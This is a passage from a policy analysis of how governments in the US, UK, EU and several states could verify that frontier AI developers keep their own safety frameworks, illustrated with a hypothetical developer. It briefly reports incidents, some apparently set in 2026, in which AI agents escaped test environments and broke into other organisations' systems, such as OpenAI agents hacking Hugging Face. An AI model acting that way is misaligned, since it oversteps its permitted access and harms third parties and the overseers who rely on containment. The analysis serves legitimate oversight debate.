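A related worry is that compliance takes up the time of people who would otherwise be making models safer. Few people can run a good biological weapons evaluation, and an auditor will want to interview those same people. Londoño comes closest to this argument, warning that a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", but is concerned with duplicated rules in general. Such a patchwork does exist, with states, companies and the White House pursuing separate, uncoordinated efforts, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026).

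METR's October assessment of Anthropic provides some evidence of how much work a serious review takes. It took the equivalent of roughly 27 weeks of one person's time. Even if Anthropic's staff spent twice that long answering METR's questions, that would be about a year of one person's work, which a large developer can spare. The FRONTIER Act's repeated reviews would require a good deal more work from the largest developers, so the worry about the burden on them is more reasonable there.

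But some compliance work is also safety work, because comparing a developer's logs with its promises can reveal failures like the gap in Anthropic's filters. Time is wasted when staff hold meetings and fill in forms only to satisfy a reviewer, which can also happen under a voluntary scheme. Duplicated rules are a separate problem, which Londoño proposes to solve with a federal statute.

### Competition with China

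In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 40% lower cost. Sacks took this as a warning against proposals to have federal agencies approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He argued that the United States had won the internet through "permissionless innovation" and could do the same with AI while addressing particular risks with targeted measures.

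The argument is strongest for open models. American officials can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model for anyone to download. If they block an American model while an equally capable Chinese one is available, the American company loses customers and the public gains little protection. The AI Security Institute found that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A 90-day review, the maximum for a first review under the 2024 Act, would take up between two-fifths and three-quarters of that gap.

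Still, the developer could keep using and improving its model internally during such a review, because that Act covered only external release. A faster process would also do less damage. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* quotes IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks" and warns that "a bloated bureaucracy" would hurt the United States in the race. The administration's own voluntary testing scheme already allows for up to 30 days.

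An annual check of adherence would not delay a release, because the auditor reviews what the company has already done. The argument about competition with China therefore applies mainly to requiring approval before release.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also asks why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission. They don't need it, but a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Amodei wants a law because it would bind competitors too.

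### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration's alternative is a two-page agreement that Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's December list has SpaceX in place of xAI. Several companies with published safety frameworks, including Microsoft, are not among the six companies.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight that the companies agreed to set up:

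1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

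The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented the arrangement as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The White House then published a list of deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. Outsiders will find some of these promises much easier to check than others:

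| Deadline | What each company promised | How outsiders could tell |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team to monitor model safety | Mostly from the company's word |
| 31 December 2026 | An external auditor under contract | If the company or the auditor names the other |
| 31 December 2026 | An announced roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | By reading the announcement |
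| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | An "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Mostly from the company's word |

The January standards are "internal", which suggests each company will write its own, perhaps after discussing them with the others. Stan points out that companies must hire auditors by a set date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that hired an auditor on 31 December and received its first report two years later would have met the deadline.

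CAISI has no stated role in the accord, including its four layers and December deadlines, and the companies hire the auditors themselves. CAISI tests models under separate, older agreements with developers, and there is no announced link between this testing and the accord's private audits of companies.

Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding. A company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure, which could matter a good deal if it wants government contracts, but the accord does not require officials to do anything.

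### Who would notice a broken promise

Suppose the invented developer has signed the accord, and the engineer again starts using the new model nine days before the promised test finishes. The internal team might see this in the access logs, and if it didn't, the external auditor might find it later. Either would report to the board committee, which would be expected to have the problem fixed. This is better than leaving everything to the staff who want to launch the model.

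However, the auditor's job under the accord is to assess whether the company's controls work, which is different from checking whether it kept the promises in its published framework. The auditor would probably check the company's rule about testing before giving employees access if the company counted that rule as a control. Otherwise, the auditor could approve every control without ever looking at when employees got access.

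The public might not learn of the lapse even if the auditor found it. In the four layers, reports go to the board, with no stated duty to publish them or send them to the government. The board committee could fix the problem quietly and still comply fully with the accord.

Defenders can answer that companies have their own reasons to be honest. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed at the White House that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, and he pointed to several layers of auditing. A company caught hiding a bad audit would lose the public's confidence, and laws against deceiving customers and investors would still apply. Defenders also fear that a legal mandate would make companies share less with evaluators.

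The best evidence for this answer is that companies have recently disclosed embarrassing failures. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during evaluations, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These disclosures deserve some weight, but the victim of a break-in may notice it and speak up first. A company has more temptation to keep quiet about an engineer's early use of a model, because the only evidence is inside the company. ARI argues that developers have backslid on safety commitments over the past year and allegedly reinterpreted requirements they had set themselves.

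Defenders can also point to the threat of legislation. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, so companies have a reason to show that the voluntary version works. That threat is weaker than it sounds while Trump is president because, as Londoño points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), any bill from the new Congress must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

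Publishing the auditors' findings would answer much of the criticism without a statute. Some supporters of light regulation already want more openness about the White House's separate scheme for testing models. Only the participating companies were to know its details, according to Forlini (2026). Londoño objected to this secrecy in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the text. The same objection would apply to private audit reports. Each company could let its auditor publish a short conclusion on whether the company had followed its framework, much as Anthropic let METR publish an overall judgement with the sensitive evidence removed. Under the accord, though, a company could withdraw that permission as soon as it expected a bad result.

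## British proposals to give the AI Security Institute legal powers

The British government has not published a bill to give AISI legal powers. The proposals come from MPs, peers and outside groups, and most are recommendations rather than draft laws. On 30 November 2026, Burnham called for independent experts to check developers. The next day, Khan (2026) pointed out in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that ministers had refused a few weeks earlier to commit to an AI bill or an AI regulator.

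In 2024 a government bill looked likely. Labour won that year's election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would legislate in 2025. The law would have made the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turned the institute into an arm's-length body, publicly funded but run separately from any ministry. Ministers then postponed the bill, and at one stage planned to combine it with rules on copyright, a much more contentious subject. By October 2026 Narayan was saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

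### A statutory footing is not the same as powers

Kyle had promised two different things, and Parliament could do either without the other.

Putting AISI on a statutory footing would mean passing an Act of Parliament to establish it and set out its job. At present ministers can rename it or move it between departments without legislation, as they have done, and a future government could also close it without legislation. Under such an Act, ministers would need Parliament's agreement to abolish AISI, though they could still cut its budget.

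Statutory powers would let AISI require companies to hand over records or delay a release, for example. The Climate Change Committee, which Parliament created in 2008, has a secure footing but no such powers. It advises on emissions targets and reports on progress, but it can't give orders to a company. The Office for Product Safety and Standards is part of a government department and has no separate legal existence, yet it enforces product safety law and can have dangerous goods withdrawn from sale.

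If the hypothetical developer refused to show AISI the logs that would reveal the engineer's early use of the model, a statutory footing alone would not help, because AISI could still only ask for them. Parliament could give a minister the power to demand the logs and let AISI's staff use it on the minister's behalf, without changing AISI's status. In the United States, H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a statutory footing but no powers over companies.

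### What MPs and peers have asked for

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute could not get access to some developers' models for testing before release. In May 2024 it asked the next government to name any developers that had refused, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Naming a developer would put pressure on it but would not force it to give the institute access. The committee otherwise thought Britain was right to leave AI to the existing regulator for each sector, according to its *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

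The Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for mandatory safety tests for "high-risk, high-impact models", as a member of the committee told the House in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). The member stressed that the rules must be proportionate and should not shut out smaller companies or limit open-source development. A mandatory test could be used to check a developer's threshold determination, but only if someone else ran it or reviewed the results.

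Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in 2023 and again in 2025, but neither version became law. The bill would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and accredit independent auditors. Ministers would have had to make regulations requiring any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to let those auditors examine its processes and systems. The auditors could then have checked whether a developer had followed its safety framework. These powers would have gone to the new authority and its auditors rather than to AISI, and they would have covered many ordinary businesses as well as the few frontier developers.

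Pressure grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether he was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Ten days later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body with enforcement powers to regulate the entire AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is largely about discrimination, privacy and the lack of remedies for people harmed by AI, but it also discusses testing by regulators before a system goes on the market. A body with such a wide remit could check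 safety frameworks, but this would be a small part of its work.

The human rights committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has separately proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human abilities and escape human control. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the ban, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach. A ban would still require verification, because somebody would have to decide whether a model in development was getting too close to superintelligence, which is harder to measure than the success rate of 134 novices.

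In November a cross-party Commons committee published the most relevant report so far, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Several match the powers on the scale of possible mandates:

- No law gives the government a right of access to models.
- Nobody independent verifies developers' safety claims, which could include claims about adherence and thresholds.
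- Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before a release.
- The government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

Another gap is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The committee thinks government should make those decisions and answer to Parliament for them, with researchers advising. Developers would then no longer have the final say on what counts as adequate safety. The committee also suggests that a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary.

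The committee observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI's test contradicted the hypothetical developer's 27%, no AI law would determine whose figure counted or what had to happen next. By convention the government replies to a select committee within two months, so its reply should come around mid-January 2027.

### Two proposals from outside Parliament

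In *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, proposed making AISI part of a wider regulatory system. AISI and the regulators could compel companies to provide models, training data and documentation, and could block the release of products that looked too unsafe. This goes further than the Lords committee's mandatory tests. AISI could also use the documentation to check whether companies follow their safety frameworks, but it would still need a mandate to do so.

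Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, take nearly the opposite approach. They want AISI to depend less on early access to models and do more to build up private British testing firms. AISI had lost early access for 17 days that autumn after the White House intervened. Under their proposal, AISI would develop shared testing software and help write requirements for the firms. The UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that met the requirements, so that government departments and other customers could choose a competent tester.

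That certificate would cover the testers, not the developers or their models. The scheme is roughly equivalent to the FRONTIER Act's licensing of verifiers, except that developers would not have to hire a certified tester. It could still be a useful first step, since a later law requiring independent checks would need qualified testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that even this would take AISI beyond its present remit as a security research body and would need a political decision.

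### How ministers have answered

Ministers have had several chances to say they would give the AI Security Institute legal powers. In October 2025 a member of the Lords asked whether the government would give it "binding regulatory functions". Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, described the institute's commitment to scientific research.

In January 2026, an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if AISI found a serious risk that it would help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Narayan replied that AI should be regulated at the point of use and referred to powers in the laws for particular sectors, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April, replying to a question about compulsory independent assessments, he said that this approach suited "the vast majority" of AI systems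 and that AISI's role was to build an evidence base (Parallel Parliament). His wording allows for an exception for frontier models, but he didn't propose one.

Under this approach, AISI advises and other bodies regulate. A Lords minister said in January that the government was using AISI to make sure regulators had the information they needed, according to Westminster Brief, a website that republishes debates. The approach works well enough for an AI tool that reads hospital scans, because a medical regulator already decides whether hospitals may use such tools. It suits the hypothetical developer much less well, because if the model helps somebody make a biological weapon at home, there is no hospital or bank for a sector's regulator to inspect. And if the engineer uses the model before anyone has tested it, the breach happens before there is a product to regulate.

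Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament in September, that the summer's incidents had all happened in testing or development environments, and that existing security practices and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. This reassurance may well be right, but if companies did not follow the right practices when they existed, that is a reason to check whether they follow the practices they have promised.

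At Labour's conference that autumn, he made the weaker argument that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought this overstated the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which isn't the same as being forbidden to train. Breese also describes how the photo agency Getty Images dropped part of its case against Stability AI after accepting that there was no evidence that training took place in Britain. Copyright law would therefore do little to restrict a model trained in California and offered to British users, and it wouldn't help verify the developer's safety framework.

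The better argument for caution is that British law has limited reach abroad. Most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, although Google DeepMind is based in London. Britain could make access to its market depend on cooperation with AISI, but a foreign developer might keep its model out of Britain rather than comply. Narayan said in October that open models make it "impossible to be an isolated island", which is partly why the government wants an international agreement during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The law's limited reach is a serious objection to relying on a power to block releases, but a weaker objection to a power to demand records from companies that want to do business in Britain.

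For now ministers are working with existing and forthcoming laws. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they are considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules could cover serious AI incidents and near misses. The bill mainly protects essential services such as hospitals and energy, so changing it might put the duty to report an AI agent's attack on the hospital that was attacked rather than on the agent's developer. The Cabinet Office also promised support for AI verification, with details to follow. The Prime Minister's Office announced that AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. If the standards cover how developers should document their tests, a future verifier could use them with or without legal powers.

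### Should AISI be the regulator or advise one?

In his October speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in factories, but they had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. He argued that government needs expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison also supports giving AISI legal powers, because the inspectors could enter a mill and question the people inside, while AISI has the expertise but needs an invitation from developers.

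The main reason to make AISI the regulator is that it already employs the people who understand the tests. A separate regulator would have to compete for the same specialists or accept AISI's results without being able to evaluate them. Splitting the work could also cause delays. If AISI found a problem three days before a planned release, it would have to persuade a second body, with its own lawyers and procedures, before anyone could act.

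One argument against legal powers is that good scientific advice is often "we don't know", but a regulator has to decide anyway. With the 27% result, AISI could leave the question open as an adviser, but as a regulator it would have to allow or stop the release and then defend that choice in court. Its scientists might write their findings with the court case in mind. Developers might also become more guarded with AISI, as defenders of the voluntary system fear.

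A regulator might also want to investigate AISI's own work. One of the summer's incidents happened during an AISI test in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI stopped the work, investigated and published the results, but if it had been the regulator, it would have been judging its own conduct.

If AISI remains only an adviser, however, someone else would have to regulate, and no existing British regulator is responsible for developers' safety frameworks. Parliament would have to create a new regulator, as the human rights committee wants, or give the job to a minister or an existing body. Otherwise, AISI would keep sending its findings to people who could do little with them.

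AISI could also have some legal powers without being the regulator. Inspectors at Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which is part of the transport department, can enter premises, seize evidence and require people to answer questions. They publish their findings and make safety recommendations, but the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. AISI could similarly have the power to see a developer's logs and test results and a duty to report whether the developer's claims were true, while a minister or a regulator decided how to respond.

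This looks like the most promising option for verification in particular. AISI's staff are well suited to checking adherence and threshold determinations, and they could do so without also having to decide how much risk the country should accept. Developers would still be uncomfortable. Accident investigators work under rules that keep their findings separate from blame, but that separation is hard to maintain when the finding is that a company broke its own promise.

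## Where public bodies already have legal powers over frameworks

The European Union and three American states have gone further than Britain. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand a developer's records, test its models and fine it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that let the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework.

These laws are so new that, for now, their texts are better evidence than their results. The AI Office has had its powers for four months, and California's law has been in force for eleven months. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

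### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that puts such a model on the European market must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The duties have applied since August 2025, but for models already on the market by then, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

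The requirement for a safety framework is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice rather than the Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A developer can sign the code and use it to show that it complies with the Act, or try to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

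Under the safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework that divides risk into tiers, justifies them, and describes the safeguards for each, and must then follow it. At least once a year, the developer itself must assess whether the framework is adequate and has been followed, listing any departures and the reasons for them. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

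A developer that has signed the chapter sends the AI Office:

- **Its framework**, without redactions, within five working days of adopting or changing it.
- **A model report**, normally by the day of release, with the results of its risk assessment and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. A developer acting in good faith can take 15 more working days if it sends an interim report.
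- **Reports of serious incidents**, with a first report due within two to 15 days depending on the harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

The code only requires developers to publish summaries of these documents, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### What the AI Office can do and has done

The Commission could start enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR, 2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that amendments had just postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, until December 2027. While the amendments were still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay would not directly affect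 the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

Under the Act, the Office can request information and documents, and can get access to a model to evaluate it, either itself or through outside experts it appoints. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

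Suppose the invented developer has signed the code, and its engineer again starts using the new model nine days early. The Office could request the access logs and compare them with the framework it already has. If the developer refused, or sent misleading records, the Office could fine it for that alone. Punishing the early use would be harder, because the fines are for breaking the Act, not the code or a framework. The Office would probably have to argue that letting staff use an untested model breached the developer's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. The developer could reply that it had finished the test well before any European customer had access.

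The Office is in a stronger position on the 27% result. It could ask for the raw data and, if they didn't settle the matter, evaluate the model itself. It could also object to the 30% threshold, because the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risk whatever their frameworks say, and a developer can't avoid that duty by promising less.

The Act allows the Office to conduct an evaluation only when the information it has requested isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Act doesn't require the Office to check every model report or to tell the public whether a developer's threshold determination was right.

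In guidance on its AI Act help site, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for concerns that the dialogues don't resolve. It had been holding the dialogues for a year when those powers began, and expected to continue and perhaps intensify them. It is unclear whether the Commission's AI Office had used any of the formal powers by early December 2026.

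A fine within four months would have been surprising anyway. The Commission issued its first fine under another of its digital laws, the Digital Services Act, about two years after opening its case against the social network X. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X under the same law over sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot, Help Net Security reported. The Commission is evidently willing to investigate an AI company formally, but that law applies to online platforms, not to developers' safety frameworks.

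The dialogues may well be improving developers' practices. A company that knows the Office can demand its logs has a good reason to answer the Office's informal questions properly, which it might not have if CAISI or AISI asked. But the dialogues are private, so outsiders would not know about a success, such as the invented developer repeating its test after the Office told it that the 27% was unconvincing.

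### Three state laws with a common core

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, security and the risks of using models internally.

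When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

New York and Illinois copied most of this. New York's RAISE Act originally covered more companies, but the state amended it to match California more closely before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The framework provisions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, better known as SB 315, follow California's almost word for word.

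| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework must do | Describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Cover largely the same subjects as California's |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required every year, from 2028 |
| Who can seek penalties | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | State Attorney General |
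| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

None of these laws sets a threshold or requires a developer's threshold to be reasonable, so the invented developer could choose 30% or 90%. It could probably also satisfy California's law with a sentence about consulting outside experts where appropriate. New York would have some basis for objecting to a promise that vague, because its law includes the words "in detail".

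A developer can also change its framework. California and New York give it 30 days to publish a material change, along with its reasons. If the invented developer's model had scored 35%, the developer could have raised its threshold to 40%, released the model the next day and published the new framework up to 30 days later. It would have had to summarise the test result at release, so an attentive reader might have noticed that the score exceeded the published threshold of 30%. Under the EU's code, the AI Office would get the new framework within five working days, with an explanation of what had changed and why.

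### How California would find a broken promise

If the invented developer breaks its promise in California, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but would first have to find out about it, and SB 53 provides for no audits or inspections. The total could be higher in New York, where the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If each of the engineer's nine days counted as a separate violation, which New York's act doesn't make clear, the maximum would be $25 million. Under the act's original penalties, it would have been $250 million.

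Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement of the California law will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. A regulator with the power to inspect developers could act without waiting for a leak. The paper quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, saying it "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law's accountability provisions as vague, partly because it requires no independent audit, and notes that no single regulator is in charge.

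Whistleblowers are the best of these sources for a lapse like the engineer's. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They can go to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, which includes breaking its own framework. They don't have to show that anyone was in danger. The company must also give them an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on its response to a report. A member of the testing team who saw the engineer's name in the logs would therefore be protected, but someone on the team has to notice the lapse and be willing to report a colleague.

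California law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must keep these summaries secure, but the law does not require it to review them. The law also lets the office pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to other parts of government, but does not list the summaries among the documents it may share. The Attorney General, the only official who can seek a penalty, might therefore never see the summaries.

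Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, developers will send summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every quarter, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office can share the summaries with other public bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

Incident reports probably wouldn't reveal the lapse either, because both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model broke out of a test and into another company's systems without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the damage was catastrophic, or if the model had deceived the developer to get round its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Several of the incidents in the summer of 2026 might not have qualified, and an engineer's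 early use of a model certainly wouldn't.

The ban on false statements gives the Attorney General a firmer basis for acting on a suspicion. If the invented developer announced that it had tested the model before any employee used it, the logs would show that this was false. The developer would then have to argue that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. But if the developer published only its framework and a summary of the 27% result, it would have said nothing false about the engineer.

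The same problem affects redactions. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and although they must keep the full versions for five years, neither state's law requires them to send those versions to anyone. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office gets the unredacted framework and the public may get a summary. The public can read more in California, but the state has no routine way to check what developers publish against what they did.

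New York's new office could narrow this gap without another statute, because it can write rules requiring further reports. It could, for instance, require developers to report when each test finished and when the first employee got access. The hypothetical developer would then have to disclose the nine days or lie, and lying would be a separate violation. This would cost much less than an audit, but it would work only for promises the office had thought to ask about.

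### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) reports that a developer that becomes large enough after that gets 90 days before the audit duty applies, and that auditors must meet criteria for independence.

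*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. Checking adherence still favours developers that promise little, but it should catch the engineer if the auditor looks at the access logs.

New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it disappeared during months of negotiations in which the industry was heavily involved, the NYU Stern Center reports. Technology companies also lobbied hard against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them. This history suggests that legislators find it easier to agree on making developers publish promises than on having someone check them. Audits are still politically possible, since Illinois passed its law only months after New York dropped the idea.

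Nobody will know how well these audits work until 2028 at the earliest, and they may never take place if Congress overrides the state laws first.

### Two assessments of the state laws

Two think tanks reviewed the state laws in the autumn of 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, compares all three laws and concludes that compulsory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good argument against writing a 30% threshold into a statute. It has less force against audits of adherence, because an auditor would check whatever the company had promised in its current framework, and the legislature would have nothing to update.

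The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* makes a related case for California's law. Ziosi and the other writers think policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. A law that makes companies produce evidence is meant to ease this dilemma by giving legislators better information for the next law.

This works only if the evidence is reliable, and SB 53 depends much more on trust than on verification. The Carnegie paper seems to accept that the law is incomplete, calling it a critical first step. It recommends that California strengthen the system of evaluators and assessors, ensure that government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also recommends that the state decide which companies the law should cover and how to sort incident reports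 by urgency, fairly basic choices that were still open a year after the law passed.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on third-party AI verification, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, like those Fathom proposes, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Together they should give California a supply of recognised verifiers, but that does not oblige frontier developers to hire one.

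The state's Government Operations Agency recommended such a duty two months later. It had consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who co-authored the original proposal for regulatory markets. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent verifiers would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and limit how AI is used to build its successors.

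These are recommendations, and the legislature would have to turn most of them into law. If it did, the invented developer would face a verifier while its model was still in-house and the engineer was using it, and a state standard would replace the developer's own 30% figure. In little more than a year, California would have moved from the publication of companies' promises to proposals for nearly every mandate on the scale, before its first law had produced much evidence about which mandates the state needed.

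## What legal power a verifier needs to see inside a company

Proposals for checking safety frameworks differ first on whether a verifier needs the developer's consent. The hypothetical developer whose engineer used a new model nine days early has a good reason to refuse to show its logs. In the United States, forcing it to show them would almost certainly require a new statute, which would have to survive challenges in court.

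### What CAISI can do now

CAISI has no founding statute, so it works under NIST's powers. Congress has authorised NIST to do research, develop measurement methods and help industry write standards. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 extended this to voluntary standards for AI. The center's own mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is similarly limited and relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

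CAISI needs no agreement for openly released models such as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it assessed in 2026.

For more private work, a federal laboratory can sign a cooperative research and development agreement, under which it shares staff, equipment and data with a company. NIST used one for the consortium of companies and researchers it set up alongside the institute. The law forbids the laboratory to disclose a partner's trade secrets, and lets it withhold for up to five years any results that would have been confidential if they had come from the company. If CAISI repeated the invented developer's test under such an agreement and got 45% instead of 27%, it could probably withhold its own figure from the public for five years.

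Other laws protect what companies share, whatever the form of the agreement. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in 2019, when it ruled that a company does not have to prove that disclosure would cause it substantial harm. A federal employee who leaks a trade secret can also go to prison. The confidentiality clauses in H.R. 9363 would therefore make existing protection more certain, though the bill's limits on regulatory use would be new.

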